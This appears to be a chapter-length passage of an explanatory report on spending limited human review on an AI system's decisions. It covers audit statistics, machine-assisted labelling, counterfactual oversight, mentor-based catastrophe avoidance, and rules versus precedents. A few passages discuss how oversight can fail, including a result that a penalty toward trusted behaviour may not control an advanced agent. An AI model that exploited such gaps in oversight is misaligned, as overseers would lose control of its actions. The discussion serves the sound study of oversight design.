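These figures assume that auditors notice every error. Errors are rare in a random sample, and people in the visual search experiments missed 30% of their targets when targets were rare. If auditors miss 30% of errors, 600 clean audits count as only 420, and the limit rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which the testers refused dangerous commands, the limit would be 3.7%. Test cases like those used to measure fatigue would show the auditors' actual miss rate.

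Auditors can also report errors where there are none. With a false alarm rate of 1%, they would wrongly report errors in about six of 600 sound decisions, so a second person should check every reported error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) adds that when people label with AI assistance, the quality of their labels depends on their effort, which depends on how their employer pays and checks them. Methods for choosing which cases to label usually assume that labels are equally reliable however they are collected.

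On value questions, an audit by one person measures only how often that person disagrees with the system. Comparing the system with a panel of three takes three judgments per decision, which reduces 20 audits a day to six or seven. After 30 days with no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 1.5% instead of 0.5%. And if the panel shares the system's view of people who care for relatives, the audit will count every refusal as correct.

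### Rare disasters

Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take the whole review budget for four years, leaving no reviews for the cases that look worst. Even then, the system could be making one such error a day. The calculation also requires the error rate to stay constant, but an operator would probably replace the system several times in four years, and clean audits of an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

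Random audits are also a poor way to catch individual disasters. Auditing 20 of 100,000 decisions at random gives each one a 1 in 5,000 chance of being checked. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) describes the share of fraud caught by random inspection as a linear function of the share of transactions inspected. Doubling the audits would raise the chance of catching a given disaster to only 1 in 2,500.

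The $3/n$ limit applies to how often errors occur, not to how much harm they do. If there were 500 errors a day, they would lose less than a tenth of what the review team recovers at 1 point each, but 250,000 points, or about 45 times what the team recovers, at 500 points each. Random audits are therefore suited to finding frequent mistakes of moderate size, such as the carers' claims. For actions that could be disastrous, the operator needs protection that doesn't depend on sampling, such as making the system wait or refuse by default, or testing it on invented cases before it goes into use.

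### Giving some decisions a better chance of audit

Audits don't all need the same probability. The operator can sample some decisions more heavily, provided it knows the probability for each one and none is zero. It then estimates the total number of errors by giving each error found a weight of one divided by its probability of audit:

$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

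Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the auditor finds decision $i$ wrong and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that decision $i$ gets an audit. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Suppose 5,000 of the day's decisions are refusals that cite a personal hardship and the other 95,000 are more routine, and the operator audits ten from each group. Each error found among the refusals counts as 500 errors, and each one found among the rest counts as 9,500. A single error found over a month therefore suggests about 17 errors a day if it is in the first group, or about 317 if it is in the second. If the carers' claims are all in the first group, the audit would now include one every other day instead of every 17 days.

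The one-in-ten draw among the tied 5-point cases is already a random sample of this kind, so each error found there counts as ten. An error in a case that was certain to be reviewed counts as one. The audits are needed for the other 98,900 decisions, which would otherwise have no chance of review.

### Adding a second model's judgments

A second AI model can check all 100,000 decisions, which people can't do, but its judgments may be biased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a model's comparisons alone can't separate the quality of an answer from the model's preference for certain presentation styles. A few trusted human labels are enough to test for this bias.

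*Prediction-powered inference* combines human and machine labels. The operator takes the second model's estimate of the error rate over all decisions and corrects it by the average difference between the two kinds of label on a random sample. Suppose the model flags 2.4% of all decisions as wrong. Among 600 audited decisions, it flags 15, or 2.5%, but auditors find that only three, or 0.5%, are wrong. The model overstated the rate in the sample by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of audits.

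Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend the method to audits with unequal probabilities. Their estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions, $f(X_i)$ is the second model's label for decision $i$, $Y_i$ is the human label, $\pi(X_i)$ is the probability of an audit, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if not. The fraction $\xi_i/\pi(X_i)$ averages 1, so the machine labels cancel out on average and the estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is. A poor model does make the estimate less precise, because the variance is

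$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\,\big(f(X)-Y\big)^2\right]$$

The second term is smallest when the probability of an audit is proportional to the typical size of the second model's error. Zrnic and Candès approximate this by sampling more heavily where the model is uncertain. They report that, in experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, their method can match the precision of a plain random sample with over 80% fewer human labels.

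Their formula also shows how confident errors cause trouble. If the model is sure of a decision but wrong, $\pi(X)$ is tiny and $Y - f(X)$ is large, so the variance becomes very large. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling:

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(x) = (1-\tau)\,\pi(x) + \tau\,\frac{n_b}{n}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of audits the budget allows and $\tau$ is the uniform share. With $\tau = 0.5$, their default when they update the model during sampling, every decision has at least half the chance of audit that it would have in a plain random sample. No error can then count for more than twice what it would count for there.

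### How much the second model can save

An operator should not expect to save 80% of the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, 2024) study estimates that combine machine labels with a uniform random sample of human ones. They prove that if the second model is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. If the second model makes half as many mistakes as the system, the number can be cut to a quarter at best. In their tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the saving was almost always below half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

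The saving can be far smaller when errors are rare. Suppose the system is wrong in 0.5% of decisions, and the second model catches 80% of these errors but also flags 2% of the correct decisions. Most of the second model's flags are then false alarms, even though it is right 97.9% of the time. With a uniform sample, its labels would reduce the audits needed for a given precision from 600 to about 520.

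The same flags are much more useful for choosing what to audit. If the operator spends 22% of its audits on the 2.4% of decisions that the second model flags, it needs only about 195 audits for the same precision. Auditing this way also does little harm if the second model shares the system's blind spot. Most audits still go to unflagged decisions, so with 20 audits a day, auditors would see a carer's claim every 21 days instead of every 17.

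A more aggressive allocation is riskier. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the choices separately on existing human labels in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). One dataset contained 19 AI systems' answers to 1,000 questions, with human judgments on whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Liu and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by a machine's score, sampled each band in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels. This captured most of the benefit the scores could provide. Even the best possible linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

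Moving labels towards the bands where the machine was less sure had much larger effects, both good and bad. It lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. For that system, the machine was almost certain that the answers in the top band were supported, but people agreed only 77% of the time. That band needed more labels, but the allocation rule had cut its share from 25 to five. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a similar failure on survey data, where sampling by badly estimated uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling.

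Liu and colleagues also tried using a first batch of human labels to decide how to allocate the rest. On the 19 systems, this usually made the estimates more accurate, but the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Intervals that are too narrow are a serious fault for an operator who wants an upper limit on errors. Proportional sampling within bands is the safer starting point, and the operator can shift audits towards low-confidence bands once its own audits confirm that the high-confidence bands need less attention.

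### Dividing reviews between suspicious and random cases

Each audit displaces a review and loses the points that review would have gained. Twenty audits a day lose 100 points, the same as the 20 test cases. Beyond 100 audits a day, each additional audit displaces a 50-point case.

By comparison, finding the carers' claims would save 3,000 points a day. At 20 audits a day, the search would take 17 days on average and lose about 1,700 points, which the shop would recover within a day of correcting the system. If the shop doubled its audits, it would find such a mistake about eight days sooner and save 25,000 points, but it would lose another 100 points every day. Doubling is therefore worthwhile if new mistakes of this size appear more often than about once every eight months. An operator that has just changed its system or rules should audit more for a while.

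Tax authorities face the same choice. The US Internal Revenue Service runs targeted audits to recover unpaid tax and a separate programme of about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test ways of combining the two. Each year, an algorithm could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and then had to estimate the average underpayment across the full set.

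| How the algorithm chose returns | How it made the estimate | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | Model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | Model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | Random 10% only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
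| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | Reweighted audits | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All at random | Random sample | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced the model's bias by almost two-thirds. It also lowered the tax recovered by about 5%, although the confidence intervals overlap, so the true loss could be smaller. Choosing every return at random lowered the tax recovered by 71%, and more than half of those audits found no significant underpayment.

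Henderson and colleagues prefer the fourth method because public agencies often need estimates that are unbiased by design. But the model with a 10% random share was the most accurate when bias and random variation were counted together, with a typical error of about 10% compared with 31% for the fourth method. A private operator might reasonably choose that model to track the error rate from month to month, but would still need random audits to measure its bias. The algorithm in this test could check about 6% of returns, 30 times the share in the running example, and Henderson and colleagues warn that purely targeted selection may explore too little in a larger population.

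Some randomness in choosing cases for review also helps the system that ranks them. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that updates its fraud model after each investigation. If the insurer always investigated the most suspicious-looking claim, the model could settle permanently on wrong estimates. If it picked claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk, the model appeared to learn the right ones. Revelas and colleagues support this with simulations and a conjecture, not a full proof.

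Picking every case this way would greatly reduce the benefit of review for a team that reviews 0.2% of decisions. If the predicted gains in the running example were right and the operator drew all 200 cases with probabilities proportional to them, about 67 reviews would go to each of the three groups of cases, and the team would recover about 3,700 points instead of 5,500. Reserving 20 reviews for audits and choosing the other 180 cases by rank would recover about 5,400.

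Reviewers can do the audits on quiet days, when the shadow price is low, but the sample has to include decisions from busy days too. The operator should draw the sample each day and postpone only the reviewing. Otherwise the audits would miss mistakes the system makes when many unusual cases arrive at once.

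## Predicting what the reviewer would have said

Random audits measure errors, but they can also be used to train the system to predict what reviewers would say about cases that reviewers never see. Paul Christiano, who objected to systems that involve a human in every decision, makes such predictions the main form of supervision in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*.

Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. A human receives the relevant context and gives a judgment only if the coin comes up heads, and that judgment may arrive long after the system has acted. Whatever the result of the flip, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and acts as though the human had said it. Christiano calls this a *human in the counterfactual loop*, because the system follows instructions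 that a human would have given but almost never gives.

This differs from deferral because the human's answer can come too late to change the decision. Review then has no benefit in that case and only improves predictions in later ones.

Christiano's main reasons are that human time is expensive and human answers are slow. At 0.001%, the system in the running example would ask one question a day. Even at 20 questions a day, reviewers could spend an hour on each instead of six minutes, and no decision would have to wait for them. The "human" can therefore be a group that takes its time; Christiano's extreme example is a whole democracy.

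He wants people involved because designers can't easily write down everything they care about. For example, a rule to buy any asset whose price will rise tomorrow might lead to a bad decision if the purchase were illegal or had ethical repercussions. A system that predicts human judgments could anticipate a person's objection to such a purchase even if nobody had written a rule about it.

The extra time per question matters most for value questions. When a family asked for a dead relative's messages (case C in the earlier ranking), a single reviewer was wrong 45% of the time by the standard of a well-informed panel, and the system was wrong 50% of the time. If the system learned to predict the panel and cut its error rate to 40%, passing the case to a single reviewer would make the outcome worse, even though the system's error rate would still be high. As a direct test, Christiano suggests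 letting people deliberate at length over recorded cases and comparing how well an AI and a human predict the result.

### What the random questions do for training

Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two common problems with this. The examples may go out of date, and they may contain patterns that hold only by coincidence. For instance, if reviewers saw only the refund claims that a fraud filter had flagged, most of those mentioning a funeral might be false, and the system might learn to refuse every claim that mentions one.

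Asking the reviewer about randomly chosen cases reduces both problems. The questions continue for as long as the system is in use, so the answers reflect changes in the cases and in people's views. Any decision may also become a training example, and the selection happens after the system has decided. If the system can't predict which cases will be selected, it can't tell them apart from the rest, so good behaviour on the selected cases implies good behaviour on the others, at least on average.

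The number of questions needed depends on how well the system already understands people. A weak system needs regular answers, although many copies can share them. A stronger one can use other evidence. In Christiano's example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect an objection to a plan that involves dropping them. He also wants reviewers to stay in practice, but a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines would be enough.

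Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, any remaining failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that would also have occurred under human oversight.

### Disasters outside the sample

The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) summarises a $50,000 grant to Christiano for this work and names two open problems. The system may cause harm by mispredicting the human, and some subjects may be too complex for people to judge unaided.

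Wrong predictions are hardest to find in rare cases. At a rate of 0.001%, a kind of case that comes up once a day would reach a human about once in 274 years. Even with 300 carers' claims a day, one would reach a human only every 11 months.

Christiano deals with such disasters separately in *learning with catastrophes*, a post from 2016. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. His approach uses human judgment before the system handles a real case. A second AI, the adversary, invents situations that might lead the system to act catastrophically, and a judge checks what the system does. Each catastrophe becomes a training example with a penalty, and the search starts again. The system handles a real case only after the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe a set number of times in a row.

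This removes the need to wait for a disaster to appear in the sample, but the adversary may miss some situations. Christiano doubts the method can work alone. He also points out that a powerful system's catastrophic action may look harmless to a human, so the judge should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system under test.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the related problem of how to estimate the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on a given range of inputs. Its example assumes a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe. For value questions, people would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe before they could build such a detector.

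### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar cases

Questions asked at random are mostly about familiar cases. A system that also asked whenever a case was unfamiliar might avoid disasters with few questions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this is possible.

In each round, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a vehicle crash or a serious medical error. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe. With a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decision, that chance is 37% after 100,000 decisions.

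Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ rounds safely minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as $T$ grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per round approach zero, which would allow a thousand disasters in a hundred million rounds.

The mentor follows a fixed policy that may be imperfect. The agent sees only the mentor's answers, never the payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

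### The transfer assumption

The agent can ask less often only if an answer about one case is useful in another. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ on input $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action. The right side is the distance between the two cases times a constant $L$. If the cases are close, reusing the mentor's answer to the earlier case is almost as safe as asking again.

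Suppose a mentor approved deleting the records of a customer who had been inactive for 900 days, and the next customer has been inactive for 890. If $L$ is 0.0001 per day, reusing the answer adds at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

Similarity alone isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks the mentor about a share of inputs approaching zero is then nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to predict the right action in another.

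For example, take a million rounds with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

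The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of answers. Rules of the form "pay refunds up to $k$ days late" have a VC dimension of 1. No such rule can pay a claim that is ten days late and refuse one that is three days late, for example. The positive result requires either that this dimension be finite and the inputs not be too concentrated, or that the class be simple in a stricter sense that works for any sequence of inputs.

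### How many questions the agent asks

For a choice between two actions, the agent does the following in each round:

1. It picks a policy at random from those the mentor might be following, and favours policies that have matched past answers.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. It searches its stored answers for a similar case in which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If it finds none close enough, it asks and stores the new answer.
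4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The random questions in step 2 limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check in step 3 limits the risk of each one, so the total regret approaches zero.

An agent could avoid catastrophe without achieving much. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore extend the result to agents that must also obtain reward where some actions have permanent effects. They compare the agent and the mentor on separate runs from the same starting state, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad state falls further behind as the mentor continues to collect reward. They prove that the average gap in reward per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

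The share of rounds with a random question shrinks very slowly in both algorithms. If $n$ numbers describe each case, this share is $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 algorithm and $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 one. The next table applies these settings to a year of the running example, which is 36.5 million decisions.

| Numbers that describe a case | Random questions, 2024 algorithm | Random questions, 2025 algorithm |
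|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 18% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 66% | 45% |

Questions about unfamiliar cases are in addition to these. Even with a single number per case, the 2025 algorithm would have to run for about 1,700 years to reach the 0.2% that the operator's review budget allows. These settings are for a worst-case proof, and a practical system might need far fewer questions. But the theorem does not guarantee that an operator's 200 reviews a day are enough.

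The share also doesn't fall steadily during a run. The agent asks random questions at a constant rate, which is lower for longer runs. It asks about unfamiliar cases mostly early on, before it has stored many answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of past answers would greatly reduce the number of questions. An operator with old review records has such a set, although it may cover only the kinds of case people used to review.

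The 2025 algorithm also assumes that the agent can measure the distance between cases perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Without one, some errors are unavoidable. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a learner that may decline to answer when it suspects that an adversary has planted a case. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner into about $T^{\alpha}$ wrong answers or about $T^{1-\alpha}$ needless refusals over $T$ rounds. With $\alpha$ at one half, a million rounds would bring roughly a thousand wrong answers or a thousand needless refusals.

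### Pessimism and delegation

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assigns probabilities to many models of how the world works, rather than relying on distances between cases. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the plan whose worst result across these models is best. It defers to the mentor when every plan has a worst case of zero, or when the mentor's way of acting looks sufficiently better under a model drawn at random according to the agent's probabilities.

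This pessimism makes the agent avoid unprecedented events. For any event that has never happened, the agent can consider a model that matches the real world until the event and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence so far counts against that model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the set, so the agent either avoids the event or leaves the choice to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

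$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to the model that predicts zero reward. If $w$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, but the agent's models must be rich enough to recognise it.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They give no rate for either, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

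*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a rate. A *trap* is a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. The advisor never enters a trap and takes a best action with at least some small probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It acts on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

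The limit on the number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so it about doubles when the agent plans 16 times further ahead. But it grows more than thirtyfold with ten times as many hypotheses, so the result is most useful when the operator can already narrow the hypotheses to a few.

| | What the mentor must be like | Why the agent can stop asking | What happens to the questions |
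|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Answers transfer between similar cases | Their share approaches zero at a known but slow rate |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows some policy the agent considers possible | The true world is among the agent's models | Their probability approaches zero at an unknown rate |
| Kosoy | Avoids traps and sometimes takes a best action | The truth is on a finite list | Their number grows with the fourth root of the horizon |

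An agent that meets Plaut and colleagues' standard may be no better than its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to do almost as well as possible from an advisor who is safe but otherwise mediocre.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) is closer to Christiano's proposal because its agent only imitates a demonstrator. The agent keeps several models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If two plausible models put the chance that the demonstrator would pay a claim at 90% and 60%, the agent pays with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

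A prediction is a less reliable safeguard when it only restrains a system that has another goal. Developers often train language models to earn reward while penalising them for straying from a model that predicts trusted behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show mathematically that this penalty may fail to control an advanced agent, and they found signs of the problem when they fine-tuned a language model. Their alternative penalises actions that the trusted person might not take.

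### What carries over to value questions

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from answers and never finds out whether an action did harm. The algorithm therefore still works for value questions, where no later event reveals who was right.

But the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor would refuse every carer's claim, an agent that did the same would have zero regret. Kosoy's advisor must never make an irreparable mistake, and on a moral question the operator can't verify from the record that the advisor meets this condition.

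The mentor must also follow one fixed policy, but members of a review team disagree with each other and become stricter or more lenient during a shift. Suppose all the imitator's models agree that the team pays a certain kind of claim 60% of the time. No probability is left over for questions, so the agent pays 60% of such claims at random, refuses the rest and never asks. It has learned the team's behaviour perfectly, including the variation that depends on which clerk happens to get the claim. Predicting a panel's verdict would avoid copying that variation, although the panel's views may change over the years. An agent that has almost stopped asking may take a long time to notice such a change, whereas Christiano's coin keeps producing fresh answers.

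Questions that closely divide people may never become rare. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies a learner that can check any case and must keep its error rate under a cap. The cases it has to check are those near the boundary between the two answers. For a value question, these include claims that a panel would barely accept or barely refuse, where a small change in the facts could change the verdict.

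The transfer assumption also depends on how the agent measures the distance between cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two cases far apart. The same problem arises if two families each ask for a dead relative's messages, and the files match except that one of the dead had asked the service to delete everything. The agent can recognise the difference only if its distance measure gives that request more weight than the age of the account or the number of messages, and choosing those weights already answers much of the moral question.

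### Options unlike anything seen before

The assumption is even less reliable when the options are new. Suppose the service adds a feature that imitates a dead person in conversation, and a family asks for it. Reviewers have ruled on many requests to release messages, but never on a request like this one.

If the system treats the imitation as a new action, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm will find no stored answer that recommends it and will refer the case to the reviewer. If the system instead classifies it as "grant the family's request", the case may look familiar because the family, the account and the paperwork resemble earlier ones. The system would then reuse an answer to a different question without detecting the mismatch.

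Caution without a mentor can't solve this problem. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can act or abstain. Abstaining has a payoff of zero. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, and the loss may grow with the distance from familiar cases. They prove that if every case is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero.

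The proof considers two possible worlds, one where acting is always good and one where it is very bad. With 1,000 rounds, cases at a distance of 1,000 and $L = 1$, acting even once loses about 1,000 points in the bad world, while never acting gives up 1,000 points in the good one. If both worlds are equally likely, either choice has an expected regret of about 500 points, and the agent can't find out which world it is in without acting.

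Abstaining can also cause harm, since a family may suffer while a service waits to decide. The theory requires a safe default action, and on a value question the operator may have to make a moral judgment to identify one.

Asking a reviewer is better than guessing what they would say, but the reviewer may not have an opinion yet. A reviewer with six minutes might approve an imitation of a dead person and regret it after a day's thought. The longer deliberation that Christiano proposes gives people time to form a view. Until they do, the system can predict their verdict only from their verdicts on similar cases, and it may choose the wrong cases for comparison.

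Cohen and Hutter's agent would probably leave the first such request to the mentor. Once the mentor approves one, however, there is a precedent, and the guarantee no longer covers the next request, even if the dead person in that next request had objected to being imitated. An operator shouldn't rely on the system to detect that an option is new. The operator usually knows when it has added a feature or given an agent a new tool, and it can use a fixed rule to send the first requests involving the addition to human reviewers, whatever the system predicts they will say.

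## Settling many cases with one ruling

If every request to imitate a dead relative goes to a reviewer, reviewers will soon be answering the same question several times a day. They could instead answer it once, in a form the system can apply to later requests, so that an hour of review would settle many requests.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses when it is worth settling many legal cases at once. A *rule*, such as a speed limit, settles what is allowed before people act. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was allowed. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more for people to follow and for courts to apply. A rule is therefore worth creating when the same question comes up often, in cases similar enough for one answer to fit.

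The online shop applies a standard if it asks its clerk to pay late refund claims when the customer had a good reason. A rule might be to pay any claim up to 30 days late if a close relative died before the deadline. A rule saves more human time here than in law, because software can apply it with almost no human involvement. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. A bereaved customer who can read the shop's rule knows whether to send the parcel back.

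### When a rule breaks even

Suppose this rule takes 40 hours to write, including the time to read old claims and hear objections, and the clerk would otherwise spend six minutes reviewing each claim it covers. The rule then saves time only after the 400th claim. The shop would reach that point in 40 days if it received ten such claims a day, but at one a week it would need almost eight years and should go on reviewing them one by one.

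The rule will also misjudge some claims that the clerk would have got right. If $p$ is the shadow price of a minute of review, the number of cases needed to break even is

$$n = \frac{pW}{pm - qs}$$

where $W$ is the number of minutes spent on writing the rule, $m$ is the length of a review, $q$ is the extra share of cases that the rule misjudges, and $s$ is the loss from each mistake. At the running example's shadow price of 5 points per six-minute review, writing the rule costs 2,000 points. If each mistake loses 50 points, a rule that misjudges 2% more claims than the clerk breaks even at 500 claims, and one that misjudges 5% more breaks even at 800. At 10% it never does, because the mistakes lose as much as the rule saves.

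A rule can be detailed. Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law should be from the choice between rules and standards. If another 20 hours spent on exceptions reduced the extra mistakes from 5% to 2%, the shop would use 1,000 points and save 1.5 points per claim, so it would recover the 1,000 points after about 670 claims.

### A different order of priority

The break-even calculation assumes that the clerk would have reviewed every claim. In the running example, most cases never get a review, so a ruling that covers them saves no review time. It helps by stopping the system from repeating the same mistake.

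The per-case score, which divides the gain from a review by its length, does not count this benefit. Suppose 300 customers a day want to return a gift without a receipt, and the system's decisions lose an average of 1 point per claim compared with a sound ruling. About once every ten days, the system also has to decide whether to delete the records of a customer in a legal dispute, and reviewing that decision gains 50 points. The table assumes that either ruling would take 40 hours, last 100 days and be as accurate as a reviewer.

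| Question | Cases in 100 days | Gain per case | Points per minute, reviewed one by one | Points per minute, settled by a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift without a receipt | 30,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 12.5 |
| Records in a dispute | 10 | 50 | 8.3 | 0.2 |

Reviewing a single gift claim yields far less per minute than the shadow price of 0.83 points, so none would reach a person if each were considered separately. If one ruling can settle them all, that ruling takes priority over reviewing the deletions. The deletions are too rare to justify a rule, but each one is still worth reviewing.

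The order depends on how similar the gift claims are. If one ruling fit only half of them, it would recover 6.25 points per minute, and the deletions would come first.

The number of points lost also depends on how quickly the reviewers make the ruling. The four reviewers could spend ten hours a day on the gift ruling for four days and give up only 5-point reviews, losing 2,000 points in total, which the ruling would recover in a week. If they dropped everything else and finished in two days, they would also miss the 50-point cases and lose 11,000 points.

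### Deciding by precedent

A panel can also decide one case carefully and use the decision to guide similar ones. This takes less work at the start than writing a rule, because the panel doesn't have to foresee other cases. If the panel spends an hour on a claim and its decision settles ten more that would have taken six minutes each, it has saved as much time as it spent. But someone has to compare each new case with the old one.

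Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a method with three steps:

1. Software finds the past cases whose text is most similar to the new case.
2. A person or a language model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities judged whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, in two groups, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group had seen toxic content online, and the other had also been targeted by it. Participants worked either from written guidelines or from 15 similar past cases. The right answer was the decision on record for the participant's community or group.

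In four of the five groups, people who used precedents were right 16 to 23 percentage points more often than people who used guidelines. Language models improved by 21 to 33 points in the same four groups. In the fifth, the AmItheAsshole community, the differences were not significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents may clarify less there because the community tolerates ambiguous comments.

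In the four groups that improved, the gain depended on making the precedents binding. Participants also gave their own final verdict after reading the past cases, and in these groups those verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines. People could recognise which old cases were relevant but didn't reliably follow them. In AmItheAsshole, however, participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines, so binding precedents are not the best choice for every community.

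The test used existing guidelines, not rules that someone had spent 40 hours writing for these particular disputes. The past decisions came from the same records as the right answers, so they were guaranteed to be reliable. Within those limits, the experiment supports using precedents where a community has consistent but unwritten habits. Applying precedents with language models takes less human effort, since human participants had to read up to 15 old cases to decide one new one.

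Precedents can also guide the production of training data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people checked a set of comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Whenever a model trained on the data misjudged one of these pairs, software retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After eight rounds, a fully automatic stage extended the process to tens of millions of pairs, of which 26 million went into the final training set.

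### Which judgments people should label

A *preference label* records which of two answers to the same request a person or a model judged better. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then use it to train other systems. One label can therefore influence a very large number of later decisions, including those on questions that no rule covers.

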